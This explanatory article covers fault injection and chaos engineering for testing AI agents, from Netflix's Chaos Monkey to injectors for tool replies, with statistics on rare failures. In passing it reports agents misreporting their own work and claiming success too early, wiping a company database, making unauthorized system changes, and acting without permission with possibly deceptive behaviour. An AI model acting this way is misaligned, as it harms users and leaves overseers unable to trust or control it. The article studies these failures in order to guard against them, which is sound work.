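# Fault injection and chaos engineering as substitutes for natural failures of AI agents

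## What does it mean to break a system on purpose?

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a chosen fault into a system and recording what follows. Engineers have long done this in laboratories, to processors, memory and the software that runs on them. Chaos engineering is a later form that large internet companies developed in the 2000s and 2010s. Their engineers inject faults into a running service, traditionally the one customers are using, to test a stated expectation about how well it will keep working. By 2026 researchers were applying both methods to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading their results.

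Accidents and deliberately injected faults both show engineers where a system is weak. Accidents tend to happen at bad times and harm customers, whereas engineers can inject a fault on a weekday morning with the right people watching, and can usually remove it.

### Fault, error and failure

The field of dependable computing distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or judged cause of an error.

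Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent calls the booking tool, which reports success but saves nothing, because a bug in its code drops changes when the database is busy. That bug is the fault. It may have been dormant, or present without doing harm, for months until a busy afternoon activated it. The error is the stale database entry, which still lists Tuesday. The failure occurs when the tool returns the false success message to the agent.

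The chain then repeats in the agent. As Avižienis and colleagues describe it, when one component fails, its failure appears as an external fault to any component that depends on it. The false message is therefore a failure of the tool and a fault for the agent. It causes an error in the agent's record of the task, which now includes a change that never happened. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight leaves on Thursday, the agent has failed too.

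An experimenter who wants to study the agent can therefore ignore the database bug and hand the agent a false success message. Many errors never reach the outside of a system, though. An agent that looked up the booking before replying would find Tuesday there and could correct its record. Fault injection tests whether an error stops inside the system or reaches the customer.

Chaos engineers distinguish less strictly between "fault" and "failure". Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) admit in a footnote to *Automating chaos experiments in production* that they sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as their industry does. Most of what Netflix, their employer, calls "failure injection" is fault injection in the strict sense.

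### From the laboratory to the live service

Early laboratory methods were physical. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer's *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) describes probes that force current onto a chip's pins, and sockets that sit between a chip and its board and alter the signals passing through. A Swedish tool called FIST used radiation. Its builders put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber with a source of heavy ions. They exposed one processor and used the other as a reference to detect bits flipped by the radiation. Software tools produced similar faults more cheaply by overwriting a register or memory location while a program ran.

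Hsueh and colleagues stated that fault injection is suited only to studying emulated faults and cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures. The experimenter decides when a fault occurs, so the results contain no information about how often it would occur naturally.

Amazon moved the practice out of the laboratory in the early 2000s. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed a programme there called GameDay. Staff heard months ahead that an exercise was coming, perhaps the loss of an entire data centre, but they didn't know which data centre or exactly when. Robbins's team then switched off the power to a real facility. These exercises exposed what Robbins called latent defects, problems that appear only after something else has broken. In some cases, the monitoring systems that engineers needed for the recovery also failed.

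Google began its own drills in 2006, when its site reliability engineers, who keep services dependable for users, founded a programme named DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing). According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, they had noticed that emergencies are much easier to analyse when they are not real. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the programme, describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters. The testers took down a data centre, and some teams had planned for that by moving their services onto their own workstations. But the testers had also disconnected the headquarters campus, so the workaround failed. Login systems then broke in ways that many had not anticipated and locked most teams out of their machines. The drills also caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

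Netflix automated this practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that picks virtual machines at random and shuts them down. It built the tool after moving its service onto servers rented from Amazon. *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (2010) reproduces a description of it from December 2010 by John Ciancutti of Netflix. The following summer, Netflix (2011) explained the reasoning by comparing it to preparing for a flat tyre. A driver who wants to be sure of changing a wheel on the motorway, at night and in the rain, could puncture a tyre in the driveway every Sunday and practise. That would be expensive with a car, but the equivalent exercise costs almost nothing on rented servers.

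*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chaos Monkey led Netflix engineers to design every service to survive the loss of a machine. The company went on to larger faults, up to an exercise called Chaos Kong that simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect traffic as though the region had failed.

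### How a chaos experiment runs

The 2017 paper also turned these habits into a method with a hypothesis and a control group. Its running example is the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching.

The engineers first define the *steady state*, a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of people who start streaming a video each second, which varies predictably over the day and, unlike processor load, reflects what users experience. The engineers then form a *hypothesis*, in this case that the rate of stream starts will stay about the same when the bookmarks service is broken. Without bookmarks, a film should start from the beginning, but people should still be able to watch it.

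To test this, engineers inject the fault for some users and compare them with others whom they leave alone. Basiri and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper how Netflix's automated platform does it. The platform builds two small copies of the server cluster under study, one for a treated group of users and one for a control group. In the paper's example, the full cluster has 180 servers and each copy has two. The platform then randomly assigns 1% of users to each group. Requests from treated users carry a tag that makes every call to the bookmarks service return an error, while requests from control users carry no such tag. Because both groups use identical small clusters at the same time, any difference in stream starts beyond chance is hard to attribute to the time of day or the smaller cluster.

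Engineers call the most damage an experiment could do if it went wrong its *blast radius*, and much of the platform is designed to keep it small. Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays. Together, the experiments in progress may affect no more than 5% of traffic in any one region. The platform also halts an experiment automatically if customers suffer too much. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is typically five minutes old, which is too slow for this, so a separate process counts stream starts in each group and reports once a second.

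When the run ends, the platform removes the tag and dismantles the copies, and the engineers compare the groups. If the groups differ, the engineers have found something to repair before it breaks for everyone. If the groups match, they can be somewhat more confident in the system, though that confidence fades as the software changes. Netflix engineers change theirs hundreds of times a day, so Basiri and colleagues want experiments to repeat automatically.

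Fault injection tests error-handling code, which seldom runs and so gets less scrutiny than the rest. Developers are tempted to test little beyond the "happy path", the route software takes when nothing goes wrong. The 2017 paper cites a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling nonfatal errors.

Netflix also insists on experimenting in production, meaning on the live service, because no test environment reproduces everything. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the practitioners' own manifesto, takes the same position. Others seem less committed. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of practitioners' writing, found that the steady state and the hypothesis were among the most frequently discussed elements, but that surprisingly few sources discussed running experiments in production.

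### How an agent differs from a server

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, often called the harness, connects the model to the tools. In the booking case, the harness gives the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to call the booking tool with a reference number and date. The harness makes the call and adds the tool's reply to the record. The model reads the record and produces the next step, which may be another tool call or a message to the customer. The cycle repeats until the task ends or the harness reaches a limit. Some agents also keep information between tasks or pass work to other agents.

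The tool's reply is a natural place to inject a fault, because it is the agent's only evidence of what happened in the database unless the agent checks separately. *AgentCheck* (2026), a system for testing agents, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the replies.

When a call to the bookmarks service fails, a Netflix server responds as an engineer programmed it to, by timing out, trying another machine or falling back on a default. An engineer can list these responses by reading the code, but can't do the same for an agent, because the agent interprets the error. It reads the message as text, along with everything else in the record, and chooses its next action from whatever its tools permit. It might try again, look for a workaround, ask the customer, or claim to have succeeded when it has not. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents respond differently to the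 same error depending on how it reaches them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults of content, timing and format into tool replies to test how agents interpret errors and try to recover.

An agent's attempts to recover from a fault can do harm. Servers have a similar problem, since badly tuned retries can flood a struggling service with traffic, but an agent can go wrong in more ways. If a booking tool saves a change but its reply gets lost, an agent that calls the tool again may charge the customer twice, and one that cancels the old booking to start over may lose the seat. Engineers guard against the double charge by making operations idempotent, so that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Idempotency doesn't protect against losing the seat, which illustrates the general point in the title of a fault-injection study of agents'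 tool actions, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026).

Agents can also act quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Monitoring data five minutes old would be too late to prevent that, and an automatic stop might not be much better. Calls to Netflix's bookmarks service go through again once Netflix withdraws its tag, but stopping an agent does not restore what it has deleted. The blast radius of an experiment therefore depends heavily on what the agent's tools can reach.

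The steady state also needs to be redefined. Counting finished conversations would score the booking case as a success, because the agent replied promptly and the customer left satisfied. The measure has to compare what the agent told the customer with what the database holds. The control group is easier to adapt, since it can be a run of the same task without the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same inputs across five agent systems. A single pair is weak evidence, though, because a model may act differently on two runs of the same task.

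The usual benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out tool failures because they assume that tools answer correctly and on time. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) describes itself as the first systematic application of chaos engineering to the evaluation of such agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which concerns faults in messages between agents, gives a reason for injecting faults that is familiar from servers: many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.

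An agent's own failures may also become rare. As long as agents fail often, developers can learn a lot from records of ordinary use. Once agents seldom fail, a clean record is hard to interpret, because the agent may cope well with trouble or may have met very little. Developers can plant faults to create trouble, but somebody has to think of each fault, build it and decide when it should strike, and the failures that worry developers most may be ones nobody has thought of. The question is how much planted faults can still teach developers about their agents once natural failures, the ones whose causes nobody planted, are rare.

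## What is lost when natural failures become rare, and which part can an injected fault replace?

Agents still fail often in ordinary use, though seldom disastrously. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer had to correct the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 after discarding poorly supported cases. In more than a fifth of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early.

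In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was lost effort and trust, and another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. The count is rough because the model that graded severity agreed with the human experts' verdict only 64% of the time. The logs also leave out any failure that developers overlooked or quietly fixed. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

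Other evidence points to frequent failure. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, some agents made changes to their computing environment that they shouldn't have in as many as 53% of runs on system tasks, often while appearing to finish the job. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The news site Common Dreams described a study that collected nearly 700 incidents of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's users or makers don't share, from users' posts on X over about six months. The last two figures are counts, and can't be converted to rates without the total number of tasks.

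Some kinds of natural failure are therefore already rare, while others are still common. Developers have plenty of natural cases for estimating how often a coding agent ignores instructions, but very few for estimating how often it destroys something irreplaceable.

### What developers get from natural failures

Natural failures show developers how often an agent goes wrong, reveal problems nobody had imagined, give responders practice and prove that a danger is real. Injected faults replace some of these benefits much better than others.

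Practice at handling failures is the easiest part to replace. Amazon and Google built their drills around it, and an engineer who restores a service learns much the same whether a storm or a colleague cut the power. Responders to agent failures might rehearse an incident like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of agents' hacking abilities. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. Another laboratory could test whether its own team would notice such transfers by sending harmless traffic of the same kind.

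That laboratory would copy an incident that has already happened. Discovering a new kind of failure on purpose is harder. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's report as describing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and adds that they were more severe than the institute had anticipated, even though anticipating dangerous behaviour is a large part of its job. Injected faults can still have unexpected effects, like the login failures in Google's earthquake drill, but somebody has to think of the fault first.

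Injected faults are also weaker evidence than natural failures, because a sceptic can always reply that the agent misbehaved only because the situation was contrived. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) partly accept this objection in *Scheming in the wild*. They argue for collecting real incidents because tests for scheming demonstrate behaviour that may not occur in real settings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar distinction in its scale of warnings. Signs that appear only in research or controlled tests count as Level 1. Level 2 requires either isolated incidents in production or several research findings that converge on the same sign. In August 2026 the institute placed that summer's incidents, including AISI's, at Level 2. Its commentary, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, called for sustained attention from policymakers.

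### Splitting the rate of harm

How far injection can replace natural failures as a source of rates is partly a matter of arithmetic. An agent's rate of harm depends on how often it meets trouble and on what it does then. A *trigger* is any circumstance, natural or planted, that gives the agent an occasion to fail. If each task contains exactly one trigger, then:

**rate of harm per task = the sum, over all triggers, of P(trigger) × P(harm given trigger)**

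P(trigger) is the share of ordinary tasks in which the trigger occurs. P(harm given trigger) is the agent's *conditional failure rate*, counting only failures that do harm. Agents sometimes fail without provocation, so the list of triggers has to include "nothing unusual happened".

An experimenter who injects a fault makes the trigger certain. The experiment can therefore measure P(harm given trigger) but not P(trigger), a limit that Hsueh and colleagues recognised. It also covers only the triggers that someone has listed.

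Suppose the booking tool reports success without saving the change in 1 task in 10,000. The agent nearly always looks up the booking before it replies, finds the old date and tries again. But 2% of the time it skips the check, and the customer goes to the airport on the wrong day. The rate of harm from this trigger is 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002, or two tasks in a million.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a formula for estimating how many tasks a developer would have to watch to see the failure happen. The paper treats software as receiving a stream of inputs from an unpredictable environment, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. The chance that *n* inputs all pass without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

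For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

At two harmful cases per million ordinary tasks, 3/*p* is 1.5 million tasks. If the developer plants the false success message in every run, *p* is 0.02 and 150 runs are enough. Only about 150 of the 1.5 million ordinary tasks would contain a false success message, so with injection the developer doesn't have to run the roughly 1,499,850 that wouldn't.

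Injecting a fault also reduces the work of checking. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must work out whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. That matters for agents because many of their failures are hard to notice. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes experiments that disrupted messages between agents. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem, and the figure was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. To find one harmful case among 1.5 million bookings, the airline would have to compare every agent reply with the database, whereas an experimenter who planted the false message already knows what the database holds.

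Only runs in which the agent received the false message can count toward the 150. Some runs end before the planned fault occurs, and *When Messages Go Wrong* excludes them from its analysis. Counting them as successes would make an agent look more robust than it is.

### The rule of three

A developer can use the same arithmetic to bound the failure rate after seeing no failures. If the agent handles all 150 planted messages correctly, its conditional failure rate might be zero, or the developer might have been lucky. An agent with a conditional failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ chance of handling every message correctly. That chance is 5% when *p* is again about 3/150, or 2%, and smaller at higher rates.

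Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

For the airline, 150 clean injected runs put the failure rate after a false success message below 2%. Multiplying that by a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an upper bound of two tasks per million harmed by false success messages. 1.5 million clean ordinary tasks give the same bound, but for harm from every cause, including causes that nobody has listed. The injected test needs 10,000 times fewer runs because it covers only one known cause.

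Adding such limits together can overstate the total risk. Suppose the airline lists twenty triggers, each occurring in 1 task in 10,000, and runs 150 clean tests of each. Every trigger gets a limit of two harms per million tasks, and the twenty limits add up to forty per million. But the true total could be that high only if the airline had been lucky in all twenty sets of tests. Treating the 3,000 clean runs as a single result gives a limit of about two per million for all twenty triggers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. It recommends stating openly what one already believes about the risk and carrying the full uncertainty through those calculations.

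### How far testing can go

Engineers met these limits long before AI agents existed, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

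Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without failing is one half. So after 1.5 million clean bookings, this observer should give even odds of another 1.5 million. To be much more confident, the observer would need grounds other than the clean run.

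A developer might trust a new agent because earlier ones were safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered the equivalent argument for software methods that had always worked before. An observer who starts from ignorance and has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the chance of another at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five safe predecessors would give 6/7, or about 86%. Even that is probably generous, because the formula assumes the new agent resembles the earlier ones.

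Agents are easier to test than flight computers in that a company can run thousands of copies at once, and a popular agent may complete 1.5 million tasks in ordinary business. But relying on natural failures to find problems brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini examined the records of one command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

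Injection postpones this problem for the triggers on the list. If an agent mishandles 2% of injected false success messages, developers can measure that rate easily. If they improve the agent until it mishandles only 1 in 100,000, they will need about 300,000 injected runs to have a good chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Where the sum goes wrong

An error in P(trigger) causes a proportional error in the estimated rate of harm. If the booking tool reports false success in 1 task in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the agent does ten times as much harm, and the injection experiment can't detect the difference. The airline can measure this rate, though, by comparing the tool's success messages with the database each night. At the lower rate, a million tasks would contain about 100 mismatches, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Triggers are more common than harms, and engineers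 can count them even if the agent never mishandles one.

The rate may not hold at another airline with a busier database. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. The conditional failure rate may also change if natural false messages look different from planted ones.

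The calculated total leaves out any trigger missing from the list, so even with perfect measurements it is only a lower bound on the true rate. Natural failures can reveal that a trigger is missing. Over ten million bookings, the airline would expect about 20 harmful cases from false success messages. If customers report 50, and the other listed triggers cannot account for the difference, the list is incomplete. Once natural failures become too rare to count, the airline loses this check and has only the broad limit that a clean record provides.

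Triggers can also arrive together. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", rather than because some measurable stress has grown too high. In the booking case, the busy database that makes the tool drop changes may also make the agent's lookup time out, so that the agent cannot check. Suppose the lookup fails in half of the tasks with a false success message, and in 60% of those cases the agent tells the customer that all is well. Harm then occurs in about 31 tasks per million, whereas an experimenter who injected the false message while the lookup was working would have predicted two per million.

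Engineers can address this by injecting the faults together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. At 150 runs each, a list of 100 triggers needs 15,000 runs, and its 4,950 pairs would need about 740,000. Most of those pairs may never occur in practice. Engineers can reduce the number by choosing pairs of faults that share a cause, as the two in the booking case do.

Finally, the formulas assume that runs are independent, but agents' failures tend to cluster. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52% chance of containing a failure if the previous session on the same project contained one, and a 34% chance if it didn't. Difficult projects and demanding developers may explain much of that difference. AISI's incident also shows clustering. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had been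 spread at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs.

Clustering weakens the evidence from a clean injection experiment as well. A developer might write 15 booking scenarios and run each ten times, for a total of 150 runs. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the developer effectively has only 15 trials, and the upper limit on the conditional failure rate rises from 2% to about 18%.

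## How is a fault injected into an agent?

To run its 150 tests of the false success message, the airline needs an injector, a program that can produce the message at chosen times without changing anything else. An injector can act on information passing between the harness and the model, between the harness and a tool, or between two agents. An experimenter can also change the files or database records that the tools work on.

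### Where the fault goes in

In many agents, the harness sends the record of the task to a model provider over the internet and gets the model's next step in reply. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), intercepts those replies. Its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect the model's text or its request to call a tool. AgentChaos modifies the code that sends web requests, so developers don't have to change the agent.

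In the booking case, AgentChaos could cut off the model's message to the customer or put an outdated value into its request to the booking tool. Either way, the fault occurs after the model has chosen its step, so the experiment mainly tests the harness and what the model does later when it reads the damaged output in the record.

Injecting a fault into the tool's reply tests the model's judgement more directly. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes an early injector of this kind, which wraps the code that runs a tool. It worked only with agents built on LangChain, a popular framework. Iannillo and a larger group then built MCP-Injector, presented in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. It sits between the agent and the tool and exchanges messages with each through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents call tools and receive results, so it works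 with any pair that follows the standard.

Where several agents share a task, the injector can alter the messages between them. If one airline agent tells another that the change is allowed for a fee of €60, the injector could delay that message, send it twice or remove the fee. *When Messages Go Wrong* intercepted messages after the sender wrote them and before the receiver read them. It targeted requests for work, results from tools, and evidence passed to an agent that checks or decides. It left the opening message of each task alone, because without it the agents might never have started. *When Agentic Executions Fail* adds faults in guardrails, the checks meant to stop unsafe inputs or actions.

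Finally, experimenters can plant the fault in the environment before the agent starts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) removed all access rights from a file, so the operating system refused to open it. The resulting error message is genuine, but a fault planted in the environment can also hide the truth from the agent. If the airline's database held a wrong date, every lookup would return it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) avoided this problem by corrupting only the value that a tool returned and leaving the stored value correct, so that a second look could expose the error.

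### The path of a tool call

MCP-Injector handles each tool call in four stages:

1. **Observe.** It reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the call.
2. **Decide.** It chooses whether to inject a fault and which one, using a weighted list of faults, a random draw and its memory of any fault already in progress.
3. **Act.** It passes the call to the real tool and alters the reply, delays the call, or blocks it altogether.
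4. **Record.** It writes a log entry for later analysis.

The third stage affects whether the tool runs as well as what the agent reads. When MCP-Injector returns an explicit error or no reply, the call never reaches the tool, so the flight is still on Tuesday and the agent can safely try again. A real timeout may come after the tool has saved the change, and a retry then risks a double charge. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* covers both cases by injecting some faults before the tool acts and others after.

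### Types of fault

No injector described here covers every type of fault. MCP-Injector, for instance, can't truncate a reply or report success for an action the tool didn't perform. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such false reports of success into a benchmark, and Kaynar and colleagues' benchmark includes truncated results.

| Fault | What the agent might receive in the booking case | Injected by |
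|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Booking service unavailable" | MCP-Injector, ChaosLLM |
| Delay | The correct reply, 30 seconds late | MCP-Injector, ChaosLLM |
| No reply | Nothing, until a time limit ends the call | MCP-Injector, ChaosLLM |
| Truncated reply | Two of Thursday's five flights, with no sign that others exist | Kaynar and colleagues |
| Malformed reply | A fare written as text where the tool's specification requires a number | MCP-Injector |
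| Plausible but wrong value | A change fee of €45 instead of €60 | ChaosLLM, Kraishan |
| Success reported for an action not performed | "Change saved", while the database still lists Tuesday | He and colleagues |

An agent can recognize an explicit error more easily than a plausible wrong value, which arrives in the expected format, so the agent can detect it only by comparing it with something else. Missing data can be just as hard to notice. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes an injector that returns empty or incomplete results with the status code that web services normally use for success. Such replies also occur without an injector. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied 15 real services and measured responses that look successful but do not answer the request.

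Making a fault stronger can turn it into a different type of fault. MCP-Injector's delay lasts 30 seconds because the connection times out after 60, and a longer delay could result in no reply. Its fault for incorrect output replaces about 35% of the words in a reply. Replacing nearly all of them would usually break the format, so the experimenter would be testing a malformed reply instead of a believable wrong one. ChaosLLM separates these cases by offering one fault that slightly changes a number or edits a few characters and another that scrambles the whole answer.

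### When the fault strikes and how long it lasts

The right response to an error depends on how long the error lasts. A *permanent* fault recurs on every matching call, so the agent has to find another route or report that it can't finish. A *transient* fault clears by itself, so one retry may be enough. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, so a successful retry does not guarantee that the next call will work. ChaosLLM's faults all lasted for the whole run, which Iannillo listed as a limitation because most production incidents are transient.

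AgentChaos can inject a fault into one call, every call, each call with a 30% probability, or only the first three calls. The last option imitates a service that temporarily refuses requests because it has received too many. Kraishan's faults occur once, at or after a step set by the length of the task. Later calls work normally, so every agent has a chance to recover.

Experimenters need to check that faults occur on the planned schedule. MCP-Injector's intermittent faults were meant to alternate between faulty and normal periods. For a tool that stops replying, each call in a normal period would have a 5.2% chance of starting a faulty period, and each call in a faulty period would have a 30% chance of ending it. In the long run, about 15% of calls would fail (0.052 / (0.052 + 0.3)).

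The released program uses the same two numbers differently. While an intermittent fault is selected, each call has a 5.2% chance of failing. Starting with the next call, the program also has a 30% chance per call of dropping the fault and drawing a new one. The fault therefore stays selected for 1 + 1/0.3, or about 4.3, calls on average, and causes about 4.3 × 0.052 ≈ 0.2 failures each time the program selects it. The experiment's log contained only 6 intermittent faults among 1,905, so the paper draws no conclusions about them.

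Injectors that choose faults at random usually take a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With MCP-Injector, the same seed produces the same faults as long as the agent makes the same tool calls. One extra lookup may change the faults that follow. The model's output also varies. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Even with a seed, experimenters need many runs to separate the effect of a fault from ordinary variation.

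*AgentCheck* removes some of this variation by replaying saved tool replies. It runs the agent once without a fault and saves every tool reply, then repeats the task with the saved replies, changing exactly one. If the agent makes a call that has no saved reply, the call goes to the live tool.

Testers can also inject several faults at once. In an example from *Chaos Testing*, a guide from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, a customer asks for a flight to Paris. The flight search times out, the booking tool has a network error, and the confirmation tool returns corrupted data. AgentChaos has eight ready-made combinations, including a delay followed by an error. *Chaos Testing* recommends testing single faults first, since those results help identify which tool caused a combined failure.

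### Checking the injector

An injector can disturb an agent even when it injects nothing, for example by slowing down every call. MCP-Injector therefore has a setting that intercepts each call but changes nothing. In its evaluation, every task ran without the injector, with the injector in this setting, and with faults. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the injector itself changes the agent's behaviour, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the faults.

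The pass-through setting added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call. None of the 18 comparisons of task scores showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. However, one combination of agent and model scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower out of ten with the injector present, so *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* does not rule out a slight effect for that combination.

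Fault-free runs also show whether the agent can do the task at all. He et al. injected a fault only after the same agent configuration had solved the task without one. But this excludes the tasks that are hardest for the agent, where a fault might do more damage.

Experimenters also need to check the fault itself. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran an automatic test on every task to confirm that each fault occurred exactly once and that corrupting a reply did not alter the stored data. Two of the faults still occurred in only 71% and 74% of their runs, because each targeted a particular tool that the agent did not always call. A fault can also occur without changing anything. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the fault that returns partial data occurred in 307 runs but had no effect in 84 of them, in some cases because the reply had only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

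### A test of the booking agent

Suppose the airline wants to test the hypothesis that when the booking tool reports success without saving the change, the agent gives the customer the wrong date no more than 2% of the time. The airline measures normal service by checking whether the date the agent gives matches the date in the database.

The engineers connect the agent to a copy of the booking system. Before each run they reset the copy so that booking K7P2QX is for Tuesday 12 January. A scripted customer asks to move it to Thursday 14 January. When the injector passes everything through, the agent changes the booking and reports the new date correctly, so the task is suitable for the test.

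For the next run, the engineers switch the fault on. The injector waits for a call that would move K7P2QX to 14 January. In He and colleagues' version, the tool still checks the request and returns its usual success message, but it doesn't make the update. If the injector instead blocked the call and returned its own success message, the tool would never check the request, and even an impossible change would appear to succeed.

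The airline can do this with a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole. The tool checks the request, makes the change inside the transaction and writes its reply. The injector then cancels the transaction but still delivers the reply, so the agent receives a genuine success message while the database still lists Tuesday.

The injector doesn't alter lookups, so an agent that checks the booking will find the old date. He and colleagues included a case in their benchmark only if they found a series of ordinary tool calls that would expose the false message before the agent had to rely on it. The airline's fault is transient, so a second attempt to change the booking will work. To make it permanent, the injector would have to recognise a retry as the same request, which He and colleagues do by matching the reservation, the flight changes, the cabin and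 the payment method.

A log entry for a failed run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 37 of 150, seed 37 |
| Tool call | Move K7P2QX to 14 January |
| Fault | False success, transient; update cancelled |
| Reply from the tool | "Change saved" |
| Reply delivered to the agent | "Change saved" |
| Database before the call | 12 January |
| Database after the call | 12 January |
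| Agent's next step | Tells the customer that the flight is on 14 January |
| Database at the end of the run | 12 January |
| Result | Failure: the customer has the wrong date |

The two replies are identical, so a log of replies alone would not show the fault. AgentChaos records the original output beside the altered one, which works well for a corrupted reply but would not be enough here. The evidence is in the database entries, which a separate program has to read directly and keep out of the agent's view. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* similarly stores its record of what happened at the target separately from the log of the system under test.

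The final database entry also helps distinguish between kinds of recovery. If the agent looks up the booking, finds it still set for Tuesday and tries again, the database should end on Thursday and the customer should have the right date. If the agent reports that it could not make the change, the task is unfinished but the customer knows that the booking has not changed. The checking program should also look at payments, in case a retry charged the customer twice.

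If run 37 were the only failure in 150, the observed rate would be about 0.7%. But the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 3%, so the airline could not yet claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. It should also run the 150 scenarios with the injector passing everything through unchanged, to check whether the agent sometimes gives the wrong date without any fault.

### What the sandbox has to reproduce

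The copy of the booking system is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting real systems. A simple sandbox might return a fixed error message and accept changes without storing them. That may be enough to observe the agent's first response to a fault, but not its attempts to recover, because an agent that saves a file and then finds it missing encounters a second, unintended fault.

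Kaynar and colleagues built their test environment to avoid this. It has real files with working permissions, real databases, a local web server with preset replies and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a planned alternative route to the answer, so an agent that loses access to one source can look elsewhere. Every run starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so one agent's repairs or damage don't affect the next run.

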